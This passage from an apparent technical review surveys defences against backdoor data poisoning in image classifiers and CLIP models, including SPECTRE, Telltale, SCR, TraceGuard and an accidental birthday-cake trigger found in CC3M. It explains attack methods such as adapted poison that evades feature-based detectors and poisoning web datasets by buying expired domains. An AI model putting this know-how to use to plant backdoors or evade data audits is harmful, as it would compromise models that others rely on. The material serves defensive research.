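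Spectral signatures failed on the same data. Tamang measured the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen poisoned image above a randomly chosen clean one. This fell from 93.4% at a poison rate of 1% to 81.1% at 5% and 54.5% at 10%. Random guessing would give 50%. Tamang doesn't explain the drop, but it may be due to the score's use of squared distance from the average. When half the class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the poisoned and clean groups, so both are equally far from it, and squaring the distance removes the information about which side an image is on. The proof by Tran and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes that less than half the class is poisoned.

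Tamang also tested small chest X-rays, where activation clustering caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average at each of the three poison rates. Poisoned images never exceeded 28% of the target class, because that class made up about a quarter of the collection before the attack, compared with a tenth for each class in CIFAR-10. The poisoned share of the target class affects these methods more than the poison rate for the whole collection.

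### SPECTRE and the missing middle range

The direction of greatest variance may have nothing to do with the poison. If the clean images in the earlier example, with poisoned images at (6, 0), had a variance of 9 instead of 1 on the second axis, the overall variance would be 8.55 on that axis and still 2.66 on the first. The method would then pick the second axis, where all five poisoned images score 0. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this often happens with real features.

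An auditor who knew how the clean images varied could whiten the data by dividing the second feature by 3. Clean images would then vary equally in both directions, and the poison would stand out again. But the auditor has only the mixed data. Whitening with the covariance of the mixture gives every direction a variance of exactly 1, including the one that separates the poison, so no direction of greatest variance remains.

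SPECTRE uses robust statistics, which estimate the average and covariance of the clean majority in a way that a small share of bad examples can't distort much. It first reduces the features from 4,096 to a much smaller number that it chooses automatically, because 5,000 images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix of the original size. If μ̂ and Σ̂ are the robust estimates and hᵢ an image's reduced features, the whitened features are

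h̃ᵢ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(hᵢ − μ̂).

The score then combines distances in several directions, giving more weight to those in which the whitened data still have unusually high variance. This helps when the poisoned data don't lie along a single line. Finally, SPECTRE removes the images with the highest scores, and the auditor retrains the network.

Hayase and colleagues tested a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, with pictures of trucks labelled as deer. The attack stopped working below about 64 poisoned images. Between 64 and 256 images, the attack worked and the 2018 method failed to remove the backdoor, but at 512 or more the 2018 method removed it completely. SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every count. The table gives the attack success rate after cleaning the data with each method and retraining the model. The clustering column is for a simplified version that removed images at random from one of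 the two clusters.

| Poisoned images | No cleaning | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, cleaning the data with either older method made the attack more successful. Both methods removed mainly clean pictures of deer, so the poisoned images made up a larger share of what remained.

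The middle row conflicts with the 2018 paper, in which the same method worked against 250 poisoned images in all 18 runs. The two teams used similar networks but different triggers and pairs of classes, so the method's success seems to depend on details that an auditor can't know in advance.

The robust covariance estimate accounts for much of SPECTRE's advantage. In the test with 125 poisoned images, the scoring step removed none of them without whitening, 51 after whitening with the ordinary covariance, and 124 after whitening with the robust covariance.

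In one set of experiments, Hayase and colleagues used synthetic clean-label poison, which a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator, had produced by blending between images. In tests with 250, 125 and 62 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed all of them, while the 2018 method removed 47, 28 and 0. The clean images were photographs, so these tests don't show how SPECTRE performs when the clean images are synthetic too.

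SPECTRE, by Hayase and colleagues, estimates the clean statistics from the poisoned collection itself, so it doesn't require a set of trusted clean images, although Gao and colleagues, whose own detector appears below, list it among the methods that do. It needs an estimate of how much poison the collection contains. It can also identify the class the attacker targeted, and did so correctly in every experiment where the attack success rate exceeded 33%.

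### Poison that stays close to clean images

All three methods assume that a network trained on poisoned data will place poisoned and clean images in different parts of its feature space, which researchers call the latent separability assumption. Tran and colleagues argued that spectral signatures present a certain barrier to designing an undetectable attack.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested whether an attacker who controls only some of the training data can get past that barrier. They first confirmed that the assumption holds for six existing attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned photographs. They then designed two attacks whose poisoned images stay close to the clean ones in feature space. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each method removed.

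| Method | Six existing attacks | First adapted attack | Second adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 6.9% | 0% |

Cleaning with SPECTRE and retraining lowered the adapted attacks' success rates only from 76.5% to 69.0% and from 97.5% to 94.8%.

These results show that the assumption doesn't always hold, but not that the poisoned features had become identical to clean ones. Qi and colleagues found that a classifier trained with labels marking the poisoned images could still partly separate the two groups. The adapted attacks also became considerably easier to detect as the number of poisoned images approached 1,000. They seem to stay hidden only when that number is moderate, but an auditor can't count on attackers using more, because 150 images were enough for the attacks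 to work.

A better score may not solve the problem. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding backdoored examples without any assumptions is an ill-defined task, so every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. For an auditor, it then matters how hard it is for an attacker to violate that assumption. Qi and colleagues found that separability held for every older attack they tried, but failed when they designed attacks to break it.

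### Following each example through training

Gao, Peng and colleagues recorded how a network's loss on each example changed during training, instead of using the network's features at the end of training. They presented their detector, Telltale, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

Gao and colleagues found that poison isn't consistently easier or harder to learn than clean data. On CIFAR-10, poisoned images with an ordinary trigger had a lower loss than clean ones. When the backdoor worked only on objects of one class, the poisoned images often had a higher loss, and under Narcissus, a clean-label attack, their loss was always higher. Telltale looks for examples whose loss follows an unusual course, without specifying that course in advance.

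The method first trains a network normally and records the loss on each example after every pass through the data. It discards the early part of each record, before the network has settled, because the differences are clearer later. Another network compresses what remains of each record into a shorter one with less noise. A Fourier transform then describes the compressed record as a sum of fast and slow fluctuations. Finally, the DBSCAN algorithm searches for dense groups of similar records. DBSCAN doesn't require the number of groups in advance, so it can return a single group when the data are clean, whereas k-means always returns the number the auditor specifies.

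Telltale detected between 97.2% and 99.9% of the poisoned examples from four dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates of 0.14% to 0.23%. It also detected 95.33% of the poisoned examples from one of the attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to make poisoned and clean examples hard to separate, with a false positive rate of 1.97%. That attack was adapted to methods that examine features, whereas Telltale examines loss. A comparable test of Telltale would use an attack designed to give poisoned examples an ordinary loss record.

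The Narcissus test comes closest to the low poison rates that an auditor might face, with 25 poisoned photographs among 50,000 (0.05%). Telltale caught 24 of them (96%). It also flagged about 305 clean photographs, a false positive rate of 0.61%, so only about one flag in 14 was correct. On a completely clean version of CIFAR-10, it flagged 620 photographs (1.24%).

The method isn't specific to images. On two collections of recorded speech, it caught 97.32% and 94.65% of the poison. It also caught all the poison in a task where a network estimates people's ages from photographs. That task has no classes, only a number to predict. (The paper's abstract puts the lowest recall at 95.52% and the highest false positive rate at 0.61%, but its own results include worse figures for both.)

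Detection depends heavily on the processing steps. Without the compression step, recall on one of the simple attacks fell to 85.17% and the false positive rate rose to 35.30%. Leaving out the Fourier transform had a similar effect. An auditor with a new kind of data would therefore need to test the whole procedure on data in which the poisoned examples are known before relying on it.

### How the methods compare in 2026

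Yang, Huang and colleagues (November 2026), in *SCR*, compared their own detector with eight existing ones across twelve attacks and three collections of photographs, using only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time. Each existing detector missed more than 20% of the poisoned images from at least one attack on each collection. SPECTRE's recall averaged 86% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on both CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), even though the team supplied it with the target class and the number of poisoned images.

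Part of this drop comes from the test's design. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have only 500 training images per class, so a seemingly low poison rate can fill the target class with poisoned images. The results for BadNets, a simple patch attack, show this.

| Collection | Poison rate | Poisoned share of the target class | SPECTRE's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 83% | 82.8% |
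| Tiny ImageNet | 1% | 67% | 50.8% |

If a program randomly picks as many images from the target class as there are poisoned ones, its recall equals the poisoned share of the class. SPECTRE did no better than that on CIFAR-100 and worse on Tiny ImageNet, where its false positive rate of 0.50% corresponds to almost all of the 500 clean images in the class. When most of a class is poisoned, the clean images are the outliers. These results are a poor guide to a large collection with rare poison, where too weak a signal is the more likely problem.

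The new method, SCR, avoids treating the majority as clean by using trusted images. For each suspect image, it mixes the features of 30 clean images of the same class in whatever proportions come closest to the suspect's features. If hᵢ is the suspect's feature list, hⱼ that of clean image j, and αᵢⱼ the proportions, which add up to 1, the part left over is

rᵢ = hᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ.

A large remainder alone is weak evidence of a backdoor, since an unusual clean image may also be hard to reproduce from 30 others. SCR therefore looks for a class in which many remainders point in the same direction, and flags the images that lie furthest in that direction.

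Its average recall was above 99.7% on all three collections, with average false positive rates of 1.96%, 0.43% and 0.23%. It flagged nothing on the unpoisoned collections. After cleaning and retraining, the average attack success rate was below 1%.

The false alarms are more concentrated than these averages suggest. On CIFAR-10, SCR wrongly flags 1.96% of the clean photographs, or nearly 1,000 images. If they all come from the one class that SCR suspects, the auditor loses about a fifth of that class's clean images. SCR also depends on the attacker targeting only one class. When Yang and colleagues removed the step that singles out suspicious classes, the false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%. At 30 trusted images per class, the auditor needs 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

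Other recent results for the original methods are mixed. *RPP* (2026), a paper on certified detection of poisoned samples, compares both methods across ten attacks. Spectral signatures caught 93.1% of the poison from BadNets but 12.1% from Narcissus, while activation clustering caught 97.8% and 9.3%. When Abad and colleagues retested defences on CIFAR-100, filtering by spectral signatures often preserved the classifier's accuracy but left the backdoor active. Over 73% of the defences they reviewed had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST (handwritten digits), and success on these small datasets is weak evidence about larger ones.

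### Training runs and class labels

None of these detectors is strictly a pre-training audit, because each needs a network that has trained on the suspect data. This is practical for a small classifier. The 2,798 successful runs that Abad and colleagues timed took about an hour and a half each, or more than 170 days of computing in total. Training a large image generator takes far more computing. Telltale also needs a record of the loss over many passes through the data. Its CIFAR-10 networks mostly trained for 120 passes, and it used roughly the last 30, but a developer who trains a generator on a huge collection may show it each picture only a few times.

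An auditor could skip the trial run by applying the same calculation to features from an existing encoder such as CLIP, but there is less reason to expect a signal. In the 2018 experiments, poisoned images stood out because the network had learned to use the trigger, and the same calculation on raw pixels found nothing useful. An encoder that has never trained on the poisoned images has not learned to use the trigger from them, although it may happen to respond to it.

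Most of these methods also need class labels, because spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE and SCR all compare an image with others that have the same label. Training data for image generators usually has captions instead, and the captions of two dog pictures may share hardly a word. An auditor could group the captions by subject, but a group such as "dogs" would include photographs, drawings and cartoons. The direction of greatest variance might then just separate photographs from drawings. Detectors that measure how crowded an example's neighbourhood is in feature space don't need classes.

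Telltale also works without classes, as the age-estimation test shows, because it needs only a loss for each example. Image generators also have a loss for each example, but a diffusion model's loss on a picture depends partly on the random noise that the training program adds each time, so the loss record would fluctuate even for clean pictures. Gao and colleagues tested classifiers and the age-estimation network, not generators. An auditor who wanted to use Telltale on a diffusion model's training data would first have to find out whether the signal is still detectable despite that noise.

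## An accidental backdoor in the CC3M image dataset

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), Huang, Erfani and colleagues looked for poisoned samples in image-caption data by measuring how densely other images surround each image in a model's feature space. They used CC3M, a 2018 dataset of about 3.3 million web images with captions taken from the text of the web pages. Their detector found poisoned samples they had added, and it also flagged images in the original dataset that seem to have accidentally given CLIP models a backdoor.

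### Poisoned images in CLIP's features

CLIP learns by moving the features of each image toward those of its caption and away from those of other captions. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to some images and pairs them with captions about a chosen subject. The trained model then matches any image containing the trigger to that subject. Huang and colleagues say that poisoning 0.01% of the training data can be enough, or about 330 images in CC3M.

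Earlier defences for CLIP mostly left poisoned images in the dataset and changed the training process, for example by heavily distorting the images so that the model learned less from the poisoned ones. Detectors designed for classifiers could in principle remove the poisoned images, but Huang and colleagues found that these detectors can fail on CLIP.

They poisoned copies of CC3M in eight ways and trained CLIP on them. Some triggers, such as a small patch, covered part of the picture. Others, such as a colour filter, a faint wave pattern or WaNet's slight warping, changed all of it. One attack was clean-label, and two combined several triggers.

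Poisoned images had much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones in the trained models' feature space. This is likely because a poisoned image's content places it near similar pictures, while training on its trigger and caption moves it toward the attacker's subject, so it may end up where few ordinary images lie.

### Measuring how crowded a neighbourhood is

Let k-dist(q) be the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour in feature space. A large distance means a sparse neighbourhood, but legitimate images of a rare subject can also lie far apart. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) therefore compares an image with its own neighbours:

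SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o).

The sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o of q. The score is about 1 if the image's surroundings are as crowded as those of its neighbours, and higher if the image's surroundings are emptier.

Suppose k is 3 and a poisoned image is 0.6 from its third-nearest neighbour. Its three nearest neighbours are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 from their own third-nearest neighbours. The ratios are 2, 2 and 3, and their average gives a SLOF of about 2.33. A clean image might have a distance of 0.3 and neighbours with distances of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25, for a SLOF of about 1.07. An image of a rare subject could also have a distance of 0.6, but if its neighbours' distances are 0.6 too, its SLOF is 1.

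These ratios understate differences in density when the features vary in many directions. Doubling the radius of a circle gives four times the area, doubling the radius of a ball gives eight times the volume, and in m dimensions the factor is 2 to the power m. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) corrects for this by raising each ratio to a power:

DAO(q) = (1/k) Σ (k-dist(q) / k-dist(o))^LID(o).

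LID(o), the local intrinsic dimensionality, is an estimate of how many dimensions the data fill around o. It uses the distances from o to its own nearest neighbours p:

LID(o) = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(dist(o, p) / k-dist(o))].

The estimate is about 3.3 if o's three neighbours are at distances of 0.15, 0.24 and 0.30, and about 9.1 if they are at 0.24, 0.27 and 0.30. In many dimensions, most of the space within a given radius is near the outer edge, so neighbours tend to be at similar distances.

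When every neighbour has an LID of 3, the poisoned image in the example has a DAO score of (8 + 8 + 27)/3, or about 14.3, compared with 1.24 for the clean image. The image of the rare subject still scores 1.

Both scores can miss poisoned images that are close to one another. Huang and colleagues illustrate their method with k set to 16 neighbours. If an attacker adds 330 nearly identical images, all 16 neighbours of a poisoned image may also be poisoned and equally close, and its score falls to about 1. An auditor can avoid this by comparing each image with a random sample of the collection. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a sample of 1,000 images contains 0.1 poisoned images on average, so the nearest neighbours will almost always be clean.

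Huang and colleagues report that their detectors can clean a poisoned copy of CC3M within 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, not counting the time to train the CLIP model that supplies the features. An auditor therefore has to do a trial training run first, unless someone has already published a CLIP model trained on the same data. The developer of an image generator could use such a published model to check the data before training anything. The detector did much worse in a later comparison by Li and colleagues, where it caught an average of 7.41% of the poisoned examples across 19 attacks and wrongly flagged 3.76% of clean ones.

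### Placeholders and a birthday cake

Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on CC3M without adding any poison. Some of the images it flagged were placeholders. CC3M is a list of links and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. If a photograph has disappeared, the website may return a standard "image unavailable" picture, which then appears in the user's copy with the old photograph's caption.

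Such pairs are mostly noise. The same placeholder may appear with a caption about a beach in one pair and about a football match in another, so a model is unlikely to learn to associate it with any particular subject.

The detector also flagged pictures of a birthday cake. The dataset contains 798 of these, with similar content and the same caption, "The birthday cake with candles in the form ..." Huang and colleagues put their share at about 0.03%, three times the rate that can be enough for a deliberate attack. (798 out of 3.3 million images would be 0.024%, so their copy was probably missing some images whose links no longer worked.) Because the captions were identical, CLIP could learn a very strong link between the look of these pictures and those words.

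To confirm that the cake acted as a trigger, Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger pattern from the flagged images and added it to every photograph in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. CLIP can classify a photograph by choosing the class whose short text has features closest to the photograph's. The team added the cake caption as an extra class, and the model chose it for 98.8% of the altered photographs.

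The tested model came from OpenCLIP, a project that publishes open versions of CLIP. It had been trained on CC12M, a later collection of about 12 million images, which presumably contains similar cake pictures. The team also recovered a trigger from a CLIP model they had trained themselves.

The result shows that the public model responds very strongly to the pattern. It is weaker evidence that the repeated cake pictures caused the response, because a search for a pattern that produces a chosen answer can also succeed on a model without a backdoor. Repeating the search with a caption that appears only once in the training data would be a useful comparison. The repeated pictures are still a plausible cause, and the team found such a pattern in two separately trained models.

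CC3M isn't synthetic data, but an image generator could easily cause the same problem. If a developer runs one prompt 800 times and uses it as the caption, the result is hundreds of similar images with the same caption. Removing near-duplicates before training would reduce the risk, and an auditor can do this without deciding whether the repetition was deliberate.

### Altering a dataset through expired domains

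Placeholders appear because the images behind a published list of links can change. An attacker can exploit this too. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how anyone can buy a website's domain name after its owner stops paying for it, then choose which images its links return. The captions don't change, because they are part of the published list.

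Later papers sometimes misquote the cost. The poster by Huang and colleagues says an attacker could acquire 0.01% of a dataset this way for as little as $10. The original paper gives $60 as the price of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million images each. Carlini and colleagues based this on domain prices in July 2023. They also calculated how much of each collection an attacker could control for $1,000:

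| Collection | Released | Images on expired domains | Images available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| CC12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

For CC3M, $1,000 would buy control of about 2,600 images, more than three times the number of cake pictures. Older collections tend to be more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release someone could already buy control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

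This kind of attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To estimate how many people that might be, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each collection and logged requests for a year without returning any images. They counted at least 29 downloads of CC3M a month, although the collection was more than four years old.

They also simulated attacks on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection. In one attack, they tried to make CLIP misclassify a particular picture, and succeeded 60% of the time. In another, they tried to make a safety filter treat a particular picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. These attacks targeted single pictures and used no trigger, so the results don't show how many images a backdoor would need.

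Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. They searched CC3M for domains that had changed owners and now returned different images. Among domains with more than ten images, they found one, which its new owner was using to show advertisements. They found no suspicious cases in LAION-400M.

As a defence, they recommend that publishers include a cryptographic hash of each image, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file changes. A download program can then reject any image whose hash doesn't match. However, this also rejects images that a website has merely resized or compressed again. By August 2022, about 183 million of the 408 million images in LAION-400M differed measurably from the originals, so strict checking could discard a large part of an old collection.

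Hashes also can't detect poison already present when the publisher made the list. The cake pictures match their caption, so they were probably there from the beginning and would pass the check. A supplier of synthetic data can avoid the problem of changing links by distributing the image files directly, but the recipient still has to check what the supplier put in them.

### Telling a backdoor from a natural feature

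The cake pictures are correctly captioned, and nobody seems to have planted them. A model that associates them with birthday cakes has learned something correct, but far too strongly. The pictures illustrate why Khaddaj and colleagues at MIT argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that every defence needs assumptions, because without them an auditor can't tell a planted trigger from a natural feature.

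The team demonstrated this by pasting computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing the label "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to classify it as a cat. The training images were plausible because cats can wear hats, and a detector that flagged them might also have to flag real photographs of cats in hats.

An attacker may not need to change the training data. In the original ImageNet, tennis balls are so closely tied to their class that adding one to another picture can make a model classify that picture as "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that adding antlers to pictures of other things makes models trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to classify those pictures as "deer".

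The detector by Huang and colleagues relies on poisoned images having sparse neighbourhoods. Other defences rely on the trigger being small, or on poisoned examples not helping a model with clean ones, an assumption that carefully made clean-label poison can violate. Some methods guarantee protection if every important feature appears in more images than the attacker can alter. This is unrealistic for many collections, because models also need to learn from rare examples.

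Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For a feature φ, let g(k) be the average output for the correct label on images with that feature, after training on exactly k other images that have it. In a poisoned collection, the label that counts as correct is the one in the data, so for triggered images it is the attacker's label. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more image:

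s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A rare dog breed is a strong feature, because adding a few pictures of it quickly improves a model's answers for that breed. Grass is a weak feature, because another picture containing grass changes little. A successful trigger has to be strong at some point, since it has no effect without poisoned examples but controls the model's output once there are enough of them. If some natural feature is even stronger, it would make a better trigger, and the team sees no reason why a defence should single out the planted one.

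This removes the attacker's intention from the definition. The cake would count as a backdoor if extra copies changed the model's response more than extra examples of any other equally common feature.

Measuring strength takes a lot of computing. For each of eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, the team trained 100,000 small models on random parts of the data. From these they estimated how each training image affected the model's answer on every other image, then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another. In most tests they removed the 10% of images with the highest scores. When the poison rate was 1.5%, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 images they removed must have been clean.

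Models trained on the remaining images were right on 83% to 85% of pictures with the trigger, compared with 11% to 76% before cleaning. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The assumption failed at first in one test with a 5% poison rate. Each model trained on half the data, which contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The team fixed this by training each model on 30% of the data. They had noticed the problem by comparing their estimates with the known list of poisoned images, which an auditor wouldn't have.

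### When filtering is as hard as robust training

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, make much stronger assumptions and prove a link between finding poisoned data and training a model that resists it. Their theory covers binary classifiers. It assumes that the person training the model knows every change an attacker might make to an input, but not which one the attacker chose. These changes, called patches, must not alter the input's true label.

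Suppose every ordinary picture has a black pixel in one corner. A model can give that pixel any weight without changing its answers on ordinary pictures, so an attacker can use a white pixel there as a trigger. Manoj and Blum call this freedom memorization capacity and prove that, in their setting, a backdoor attack can succeed only if the capacity for the allowed patches is above zero. When it is, the attacker needs enough poisoned examples, which can be a very small share of a large dataset.

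A robust classifier in their sense gives the right answer whichever allowed patch someone applies. Training for this means minimising the robust loss, the share of examples that at least one patch can make the classifier get wrong:

L(h, S) = (1/|S|) Σ maxₚ 1[h(p(x)) ≠ y].

Here h is the classifier, S is the training set and p is a patch. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise.

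Robust training can reveal poisoned data. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to pictures of dogs and labels them "cat". Robust training tries the same patch on clean pictures of dogs and trains the classifier to label them "dog". The classifier can't easily learn both labels, so with enough poison the robust loss stays high. When Manoj and Blum added poisoned examples to MNIST, the robust loss rose with the poison rate.

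They also prove that filtering and robust training are nearly equivalent. If a program can remove enough poison while keeping nearly all the clean examples, minimising the robust loss on the remaining data produces a robust classifier. Conversely, anyone with a method that learns a robust classifier from poisoned data can use it to build a filter, because the patch doesn't change a robust classifier's predictions, so they tend to differ from the false labels.

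The proofs require enough clean data and limit the poison rate to one third in the first direction and one sixth in the second. The person training the model must also be able to minimise the robust loss, which is feasible for some simple classifiers but can be impractical for others. The attack in the proofs uses false labels, so the equivalence doesn't cover clean-label poison.

An auditor of a web collection can't list every possible trigger, and may also find it hard to judge the model's response to one. Pasting a birthday cake into a photograph of a dog arguably makes it a picture of a cake as well as a dog. If "birthday cake" is an acceptable caption, the change isn't a patch in Manoj and Blum's sense, and the model's answer isn't clearly an error. The training data don't determine how much of a picture an object must occupy before the caption should mention it, so the auditor has to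 decide.

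## Filtering image-text data before training with TraceGuard

TraceGuard, a filter that Li and colleagues described in September 2026, computes features with the fixed encoders of one of OpenAI's public CLIP models. Unlike the density detector that flagged the birthday cakes, it doesn't need a CLIP model trained on the suspect data. On collections of about 100,000 pairs, encoding and initial scoring took 13 to 32 minutes, and choosing the examples took another 16 to 22 minutes.

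### Filters that judge one pair at a time

CLIPScore filtering, the simplest filter for captioned images, removes the pairs whose image and caption are least similar in CLIP's feature space. But *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found that such filtering didn't protect a CLIP model from poison. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores of clean and poisoned pairs overlap substantially.

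*VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the score with questions. For an image labelled "airplane", a language model writes questions such as whether the object is designed for flying, and a vision-language model answers them from the image. VDC removes the image if fewer than half of the answers fit the label. On CIFAR-10 and two subsets of ImageNet, which contain only photographs, it caught between 98.7% and 99.9% of the poisoned images on average, with false positive rates of 1.6% to 4.1%. However, every attack in those tests changed the label, and Zhu and colleagues say VDC is unsuitable for clean-label attacks.

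### Why poison has to act together

An attacker can defeat both filters by making each pair plausible. Li and colleagues therefore looked for examples that all push the model in the same direction, because a few hundred examples can't otherwise change a model that trains on 100,000.

Let J measure how strongly the trained model shows the attacker's behaviour, and let ΔJ be the increase that the poison causes. The attack succeeds if ΔJ is at least some amount κ. To a first approximation,

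ΔJ = R + ε Σ I(z).

Here ε is the poison rate, z is a pattern that several poisoned examples share, such as a trigger or a phrase, and I(z) is the combined effect of the examples with that pattern. R covers everything else. If R alone is too small for the attack to succeed, at least one pattern must satisfy

I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (ε|Z|),

where |Z| is the number of patterns. Halving the poison rate doubles the effect that the pattern must have.

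Two examples reinforce each other in training when they have similar features and push the model's output the same way. Li and colleagues argue that this reinforcement leaves relationships in the data that an auditor can measure, such as similar captions on dissimilar pictures. The mathematical bound doesn't guarantee this connection, which they treat as a prediction to test. The bound applies to the model that will train on the data, while TraceGuard uses features from a different model, in which the pattern may not appear.

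### Six measurements of a poisoned pair

Suppose a collection of 100,000 image-text pairs contains 500 poisoned ones. The attacker took unrelated pictures, such as a dog on a beach, a cat at a window and a bowl of soup, and ended each of their captions with "a vintage red tractor". The caption for the dog picture is "on the beach, a vintage red tractor".

TraceGuard finds the ten nearest neighbours of each example twice, once by image and once by text. For the dog example, the image neighbours are photos of other dogs on beaches with ordinary captions, while the text neighbours are other poisoned examples, whose pictures show cats and soup. The similarities below are invented and have a maximum of 1.

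Image-to-text support is the average similarity between the dog picture's caption and the captions of its image neighbours. It might be 0.4, because the captions have only the beach in common, compared with 0.7 for a clean picture of a dog. Text-to-image support is the average similarity between the dog picture and the pictures of its text neighbours. It might be 0.3, compared with 0.6 for a clean example.

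The image-text support gap measures how much the average similarity between a sample and its nearest neighbours in one medium drops when they are compared in the other. If the dog's image neighbours have an average similarity to it of 0.8 as pictures but 0.4 as captions, the gap is 0.4. If its text neighbours average 0.9 as captions but 0.3 as pictures, the gap is 0.6. TraceGuard keeps the larger gap, which is 0.6 in this example.

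Neighbour disagreement compares two routes through the collection. Going from the dog to its image neighbours and then to their text neighbours leads to more dogs on beaches. Going to its text neighbours first and then to their image neighbours leads to cats and soup. If Pₓ and Pᵧ are tables of the weights that link each example to its image and text neighbours, the disagreement for example i is

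D(i) = ‖(PₓPᵧ)ᵢ − (PᵧPₓ)ᵢ‖.

For a clean example, both routes tend to end in similar places, so D is small.

The other two features are based on phrases. Text-span frequency is the share of the collection that contains the most common short phrase in an example's text. The tractor phrase occurs in 0.5% of the captions, but if "on the beach" occurs in 1%, the value is 1%. Text-span erasure gain is the largest increase in image-to-text support from deleting one phrase. Without the tractor phrase, the dog's caption is closer to those of other beach pictures, so its support might rise from 0.4 to 0.6, a gain of 0.2.

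A clean picture with a careless caption can also have low support, and a stock phrase can be common without any poisoning. Li and colleagues tested the features on five attacks, each at three strengths with the same number of poisoned examples. The features generally separated poisoned from clean examples better as the attack grew stronger. At a false positive rate of 5%, neighbour disagreement alone detected 90% of the poisoned examples from one attack and 75% from another, while text-span frequency detected all of those from a third. No single feature worked well against every attack, and the best of the six detected 28% of the poisoned examples from BadCLIP.

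### Choosing what to remove

The features have different scales, so TraceGuard converts each into a ranking of the whole collection. Averaging the six rankings could hide an attack that stands out in only one, so TraceGuard builds five new rankings from them. The first combines the two support features, and the second uses neighbour disagreement alone. The third takes the higher of an example's ranks on erasure gain and phrase frequency, and the fourth does the same with erasure gain and the support gap. The fifth takes the example's highest rank on any feature.

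TraceGuard then counts how many of the five rankings place each example in their top 10%. For any set S of examples, the contrast c(S) is the average count inside the set minus the average outside it. TraceGuard picks the ranking whose top examples also do well in the others, and considers removing the top 1%, 2%, 5% and so on, up to 70%. Among the fractions p with a contrast of at least 1, it chooses the one that maximises

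p(c − 2).

A contrast of 4 for the top 1% would give a result of 0.020, 2.8 for the top 2% would give 0.016, and 2.2 for the top 5% would give 0.010. TraceGuard starts with the top 1%, which is 1,000 examples.

A refinement step can replace this set. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 examples are poisoned. The tractor phrase then occurs in 40% of the set but only 0.5% of the collection, so TraceGuard forms an alternative set from every example that contains the phrase. This adds the 100 poisoned examples it missed and drops the 600 clean ones. If no single phrase is common enough in the set, TraceGuard tries several phrases together. If that fails too, it looks at the top of a ranking for a small group whose feature values are much more extreme than those of the examples just below. The qualifying alternative with the highest contrast becomes the final set.

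Against MP-Nav, an attack that makes a model confuse one concept with another, refinement raised recall from 5.0% to 100% and lowered the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%. Removing more samples based on the original ranking couldn't have improved both.

### Results on 19 attacks

Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with three other filters on 19 attack configurations. Eight targeted models that match images with text, nine targeted vision-language models during fine-tuning, and two were attacks on image-only training to which the team added text. The images were mostly photographs, but a language model wrote the text in one collection, LLaVA-Instruct.

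The table shows recall for five of the attacks. Patch Backdoor adds a small patch to images and gives them false captions. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) poisons the text, using captions designed to be grammatical, plausible and varied. *BadCLIP++* (2026) uses a small trigger resembling a QR code and reports near-perfect attack success at a poison rate of 0.3%. Shadowcast teaches a wrong concept through plausible image-text pairs. CBV is a clean-label attack that uses diffusion models.

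| Attack | CLIPScore | VDC | Density detector | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Backdoor | 97.4% | 98.4% | 4.8% | 100% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 93.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
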